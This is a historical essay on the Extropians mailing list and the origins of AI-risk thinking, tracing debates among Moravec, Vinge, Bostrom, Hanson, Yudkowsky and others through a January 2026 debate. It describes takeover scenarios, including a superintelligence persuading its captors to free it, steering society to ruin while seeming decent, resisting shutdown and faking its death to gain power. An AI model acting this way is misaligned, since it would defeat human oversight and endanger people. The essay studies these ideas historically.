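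According to Platt's profile *Superhumanism*, Moravec expected robots to match people by 2040 and then displace them, and thought the robots would love us. He did not seem to mind this prospect. When the critic Mark Dery asked him about the social and economic effects in 1993, Moravec called them "largely irrelevant", in an exchange that Goertzel quotes. He said people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket", and what mattered in the long run was what remained. He asked whether it matters to us now that the dinosaurs are extinct. Dery said he would not equate failed reptiles with people at the bottom of the economic ladder, and Moravec replied that he would.

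Goertzel found this hard to reconcile with More's ideal of a superior person who overflows with benevolence. He called the contradiction both the movement's "core weakness and a primary source of its energy". The charge of inconsistency only partly succeeds, because Moravec and More were different people, and More had said he thought Moravec was wrong about what was likely. Goertzel also allowed that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. But the Extropians had printed Moravec's essays and invited him to open their first conference, so they can't disown him as an outsider. Moravec's indifference also raised the question of what would make the superior beings kind to everyone else, which More's ideal of benevolence left open.

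### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge, who later commented on a draft of Hanson's essay, forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that soon afterward "the human era will be ended". Because AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, he gave a range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

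Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In his view, superhuman intelligence could come from a computer, from a network together with its users, from very close links between people and machines, or from biology. He thought linking people and computers was probably easier than building the intelligent machine people usually pictured, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had hoped it would be safer too, but concluded that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create a "rather sinister elite", with instincts for deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

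Vinge was much less cheerful than the Extropians. He thought human extinction was possible, and that competition made the singularity impossible to prevent, because any country that banned an advance would let another get it first. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. In response, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the captors, and the prisoner would surely find some helpful-sounding advice that led to release. Vinge also argued that building strict rules into the machine would not work, because they would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

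Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, also described what failure would look like. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, but a minority thought single neurons did far more computing than others assumed. If the minority was right, computers might be ten billion times too weak. In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, leaving powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up".

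### How the forecasts have fared

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023 without superhuman intelligence in his sense, but his outer limit of 2030 remains open and now looks quite reasonable. By late 2026 AI systems could outdo specialists at some very hard intellectual tasks, though they were still unreliable at others, and they were doing part of the research that leads to better AI. A former participant commenting on *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post about a new way to browse the archive, remarked that self-improving AI used to be a hypothetical and that there are now "at least technically qualifying examples" in public. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all active on the list around 2000, met online to debate what comes next.

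Other forecasts from the circle were less successful. In the 2002 poll of the email list, respondents' average date for the next radical upheaval was 2017, but most people would say none happened that year. Individual answers may have varied widely, though, and later events make the respondents look less foolish than they would have in 2018. AI experts did not obviously do better. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes a 2005 poll of 26 technology experts whose median date for machines functionally equivalent to a human brain was 2085. The two polls asked different questions, but 2085 now looks far too late.

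In 1995 seven contributors to the fifteenth issue of *Extropy*, including Drexler, Nick Szabo, FM-2030 and More, estimated when various developments would arrive, among them indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would consume asteroids. Neither had arrived by the end of 2026, so any estimates of 2026 or earlier were wrong.

Finney (1999), one of the more sceptical members, noted in *Re: Paths to Uploading* that people had been predicting fusion, AI and space colonies within twenty years since the 1950s, while the internet had changed the world without much warning. He expected AI and nanotechnology to remain distant prospects, although players of an online forecasting game put nanotechnology in the early 2020s. He was right about nanotechnology of Drexler's kind but wrong about AI.

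Nobody has uploaded a human brain. Yudkowsky, who wanted to build self-improving AI instead, wrote in *Re: Interesting Pieces of the Future* (June 1999) that 2040 sounded about right for uploading one person, given a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb. He added that the first upload would bring the singularity, because someone could speed it up. A group that includes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has since predicted a much earlier date. *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, a post on a discussion list, relays the group's estimate that uploading will go from science fiction to an emerging technology in April 2028 and to an existing one six months later. Six months is hard to believe unless very capable AI does most of the work. Hanson guessed that uploads would come before such AI, but the progress of AI without brain scans already counts heavily against that guess.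 He pointed out in a footnote that his advice to own more than one's own labour does not depend on which comes first.

Life extension has advanced least. In *Choose radical healthy longevity for all*, Wood (2025) argues for treatments that would regularly repair the damage that builds up with age, keeping people in their eighties and nineties as healthy as they were in their twenties. Even Wood, a committed advocate, says only that such treatments "may become available, relatively soon". Nobody has yet revived a cryonics patient.

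## How did concern about AI risk grow out of this circle?

People worried about dangerous thinking machines long before there were any Extropians. The AI risk writer Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of when the main arguments first appeared, and many of them were in print by 1993. A speaker in The Last Invention's *EP 6*, a podcast episode on "AI doomers", overstates the group's role by tracing all of today's talk about superintelligence and its risks to this one odd group of futurists.

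Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would become more capable than people and replace them as the dominant beings on Earth. Good, the statistician who made the argument about self-improving machines, wrote in 1959 that such machines could bring utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he added that switching off the power might not work, because a superintelligent machine could outwit whoever tried it. Fiction writers had some of these ideas too. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines built to guard people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The computer worm in Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) fakes its own death so that it can gain power in secret. Vinge later argued that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up.

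Muehlhauser makes a narrower claim about the Extropians list. He says members proposed many important new ideas there, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed in public. His timeline gives no examples, so checking the claim means reading what people wrote to the list.

### The public archive and a thread from 1996

Only part of the archive is public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and Muehlhauser thought it nearly impossible to get everyone's permission. He gave 1998 as the cutoff, but the public copy also includes posts from 1996 and 1997, for unclear reasons. The years up to 1995 are missing, including 1994, when Wired profiled the group. In June 2000, after Wired had run an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, list member Brian Atkins remarked that the magazine had caught up with "the extropians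 list circa 1995", which may be true but can't be checked against the public archive.

By late summer 1996, members were arguing about superintelligence in some detail. On 26 August, More worried about a period when AIs would live in the computer networks people depended on. They might still need humans for physical work, but they could practise extortion on a massive scale. He wanted researchers to pay attention to the values they built into AIs. Hanson replied that More made too much of values and too little of institutions. He said that the United States is usually at peace with Mexico for reasons that have little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives. AIs that owned property and had allies among companies and nations would have similar reasons to behave. Four days later, Hanson wrote that if one turned violent anyway, people would "hunt it down and kill it", and perhaps its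 kin too.

Bostrom thought this might work against a machine slightly cleverer than a brilliant human, but he asked what would happen with one that thought a million times faster. It could steer a society towards disaster through suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while appearing "perfectly decent". He thought a malicious AI of this kind could probably annihilate humanity within decades if it were the only one in the world. Hanson conceded that everyone would be at the mercy of such an AI, but he expected no AI to be far ahead of the others, so they could police each other.

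Dan Clemmensen thought weeks were more likely than decades, because an AI could use its intelligence to increase its intelligence. Even without malice, he wrote, an AI would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it actively wanted to preserve it. Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, doubted this. He argued that a superintelligence would have many projects, and that cooperation with human civilisation would help with most of them, which would outweigh any taste for destruction. He asked for solid counterarguments, and Clemmensen replied the next day that an AI might decide that more computing capacity was the best way to reach its goals, and convert everything available into computers. Clemmensen could think of many goals that would lead an AI to do this.

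Bostrom responded to Hanson's point about policing. He argued that a self-improving AI with access to a nanotechnology laboratory might win before anyone else knew there was a contest. If progress was slower, other AIs would exist, but they would be descended from the first and might share its values. Bostrom listed three ways the first AI could turn out bad: its programmers could make a mistake, a bad group could build it, or sufficiently intelligent beings might all come to see that annihilating humans was right. In the last case, he wondered, "we should perhaps let it happen?"

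Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, was "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern debate he found in the 1996 posts, and this thread supports his observation. It is better evidence that Bostrom developed his ideas on the list than that the ideas were new. Good had already described self-improvement, and Ryan's worm had already hidden its intentions and gathered resources. The list gave Bostrom a capable opponent in Hanson, whose objections made him explain why one AI might pull ahead and why a world with several might be no safer.

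### Yudkowsky's coin toss

Yudkowsky, one of the younger members, thought the dangers were real and wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. In December 1996 someone suggested permanently building certain values into a new superintelligence, or "Power". Yudkowsky answered in capitals that this line of thought was the greatest known danger to humanity. He argued that a fixed command to protect people would interfere with whatever ethics the machine would otherwise work out for itself. He thought the machine would eventually try to get round the command and almost certainly succeed, and that it might then "squash us like bugs".

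Yudkowsky had a long-running argument with a member who signed himself den Otter. In March 1999, in a message that den Otter quoted, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a superintelligent AI. He expected uploading around 2040, so waiting for it meant surviving some 25 years of weapons that could destroy the world.

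Den Otter was more afraid of the AI. He regarded any superintelligence other than himself as an unacceptable threat, and thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he could become a superintelligence himself. Yudkowsky replied that if everyone reasoned like this, they would all sabotage each other and nobody's chance of winning could be better than one in a hundred, so it was better to build an AI and hope for its goodwill. Later that day he called the outcome "a fifty-fifty coinflip". Even after allowing for what had to happen first, he thought a happy outcome from this approach was about ten times as likely as all other happy outcomes combined.

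In July den Otter called the plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal", since the machine might find a better use for "our atoms". In August Yudkowsky wrote that it was not his job to care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them. He said a superintelligence would know what really mattered, and he did not. He would oppose anyone who tried to program human extinction into an AI, but also anyone who advocated human survival at all costs. Max More disagreed with both men. He thought even superintelligent beings would gain from cooperation, which den Otter denied, and he preferred enhancing humans to building independent AIs. He wrote that he had no interest in being superseded by something better because he wanted "to *become* something better".

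The following January, den Otter proposed that they assume a 50 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky replied. Den Otter answered that he really thought the chance was much higher.

### Did members wave the dangers off?

Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, complained that members "generally waved off" the dangers as easy to fix or as acceptable given the rewards. Yudkowsky had objected to the same passage in an earlier version that January. He pointed to a debate on the list about protection against runaway nanotechnology, in which he thought he had taken the most worried view. He also rejected the idea that believers in the singularity simply waited for it, asking whether Hughes thought his institute was "knitting sweaters". Hughes then said he wished he had paid more attention to this work before writing the essay.

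Hughes's two categories fit some of the posts. Hanson treated malicious AI as a problem with a familiar remedy, policing, and Yudkowsky treated a fifty-fifty chance of extinction as acceptable. But Yudkowsky accepted that risk because he feared something worse, and Bostrom, Clemmensen and den Otter did not dismiss the dangers. Hanson was not always calm either. In September 1996 he discussed the "Great Filter", his name for whatever stops dead matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread through space. If most of the filter still lay ahead, he wrote, extropians should become "obsessively focused" on finding and avoiding disasters. A few threads out of roughly 130,000 archived messages can't establish what members generally thought, so Hughes may still be right about the majority.

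### From building it to warning against it

Yudkowsky's plan was a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that could make itself smarter and smarter by rewriting its own code. According to Goertzel, discussions on a separate email list that Yudkowsky ran led to the Singularity Institute, which was set up to pursue this plan. The institute existed by September 2000 and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

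Yudkowsky's reasons for haste depended partly on what a superintelligence would want. If all sufficiently advanced minds end up with the same ultimate goal, nobody can do anything about it, according to a post that appears to be his in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, a thread from March 2000. If they don't, the post argues, it should be possible to build a mind that follows a set of instructions "for lack of anything better to do", and one instruction could be to offer people the chance to upload. In that case the designers' choices would matter enormously. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky tried to work out how to design a benevolent AI and how its psychology would differ from a human's.

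At that time, the institute still supported building superintelligence. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023), a critical account of transhumanism's influence on philanthropy, quotes a 2002 appeal to donors in which the institute presented smarter-than-human AI as a direct way to solve cancer, AIDS, hunger and poverty. Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. According to Mindplex, he thinks it is nearly impossible to give AI systems the right goals because developers have turned to systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

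He still doesn't know what a superintelligence would want, but in 1999 he treated that ignorance as even odds. He now thinks a goal nobody chose is very unlikely to leave room for people, which is close to what Clemmensen told the list in 1996.

### Bostrom and existential risk

Bostrom took a more academic route. He organised the World Transhumanist Association as a broader group that would tolerate more political disagreement than the Extropians did. Its founding is usually dated to 1998, though Hughes gives 1997. Several dozen people, including More, worked on its founding documents, so the two movements overlapped. The Transhumanist Declaration, drafted by 1999, said it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia" kept people from the benefits of technology, and also if intelligent life went extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies.

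Over the next few years Bostrom made extinction his main subject. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which Gleiberman discusses at length, starts from the number of people who could live if humanity settled space. He estimated that doing so one second sooner would allow more than 10^29 additional lives. Still, he concluded that preventing extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it.

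Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's future could last a billion years, each equally valuable. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that value, while lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million years. Someone who wants to maximise the number of good lives should therefore accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety. The argument is much weaker for anyone who doubts that failing to create future people is a loss.

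Yudkowsky also compared ways of avoiding extinction in 1999, and he argued for speed because he thought nanotechnology would kill everyone first. Bostrom later helped found the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

### Who thought of the paperclips?

The best-known example of AI risk is the "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything, including people, into them. Bostrom made it famous, but Mindplex reports that Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said in 2026 that he may have come up with it.

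Yudkowsky wrote the earliest known version of the paperclip example, in a message to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003 that mentioned a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented a paper containing the example at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August, and had put it online by 5 August. He must have written the paper some time before the conference, so the gap of about five months does not settle who had the idea first. Yudkowsky believes he described it in a still earlier post, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, which nobody appears to have collected. Sandberg's claim to the idea seems to rest on memory.

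The two written versions are now taken to illustrate different problems. In Bostrom's, programmers give the machine a badly chosen goal. According to *Paperclip maximizer*, a LessWrong wiki entry, Yudkowsky meant that people would try to give it some other goal, but its internal processes would settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. He did not spell this out in his passing remark of March 2003, and the explanation came much later. The reasoning predates the paperclip example. The machine Clemmensen described in 1996 wiped out humanity to get more computing power, and in 1970 Good had described a superintelligence with a pointless goal.

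### One movement or several?

In her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier traces how transhumanists' picture of the future shifted from hopes of revolutionary change, through the ethical use of enhancement, to protecting civilisation and intelligence over the long term. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, distinguishes three ideas of what drives history: the unlimited liberty of the individual, the market's power to organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. She considers them all liberal, but partly in conflict. They correspond fairly well to More's early principles, Hanson's economics and Bostrom's arithmetic.

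Gleiberman is more suspicious, and calls effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money, a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She thinks transhumanists began to stress safety as a strategy. Admitting the dangers in advance protected their project from criticism while they kept promoting the same technologies. She is right that many of the goals stayed the same when the tone changed. But the 1996 thread counts against strategy as the main explanation, at least for Bostrom. He was writing to an email list of fellow enthusiasts, with no policymakers or large donors to impress, when he argued that AI could annihilate humanity.

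In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres proposed the term TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, modern cosmism, rationalism (the online community), effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres regard these as an overlapping bundle that grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that its followers use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects, above all general AI, and draw attention away from the harm that AI already does to minorities and the environment.

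Critics replied that the label lumps together people who disagree. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine Asterisk that Gebru and Torres treat separate philosophies as a monolith. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said he had never met a cosmist. Both have ties to the movements being criticized. Hughes, who also has such ties, and Eli Sennesh called the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that ignores the groups' mutually exclusive beliefs. The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that the thesis is highly polemical and leaves out other strands in the history of AI.

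The personal connections are real, and the Extropians list is one of the best places to see them. The list also shows that its members never agreed on what to do about superintelligence. Gebru and Torres can answer that the rival camps still share the assumption that general AI is coming and will decide humanity's future. That fairly describes Yudkowsky and den Otter in 1999, but this assumption alone is much less than a common ideology.

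### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and Vita-More debated AI risk online. The main accounts come from Yudkowsky's opponents. The Human+ AI Project, which organised the debate and has its page on Vita-More's website, calls his position "extreme" and accuses him of treating speculation as prediction. Mindplex's reporter writes openly as a member of the transhumanist camp.

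Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He said an AI could kill people without hating them, simply because it wanted their atoms for something else. Den Otter had told him almost the same thing in 1999. Yudkowsky proposed a global treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call this policy a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war.

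More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI. Everyone alive is dying of ageing, he said, and AI could help prevent it. Both he and Yudkowsky have changed their positions a lot since 1999, when Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI and More preferred to enhance people. Their disagreement is partly about whose lives count. Decades of delay may mean death for people alive now but hardly matter in Bostrom's arithmetic. But More's argument also requires reasonable odds of surviving AI, because people alive now gain nothing if it kills them.

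Mindplex attributes several further arguments to the other participants without saying who made which, so Sandberg's own position is unclear. They favoured many imperfect layers of protection over Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety, and defences such as vaccines over total control. Layers work well when they fail for unrelated reasons, but they would work less well against a machine looking for a way through all of them. Some also suggested enhancing human brains, perhaps by merging with AI, but Yudkowsky was sceptical.

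Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." The reporter took this to mean that people can live with some misalignment in AI too. People can live with it among themselves partly because nobody is powerful enough to do without everyone else. In September 1996, Bostrom and Hanson were arguing about whether a superintelligence would be.
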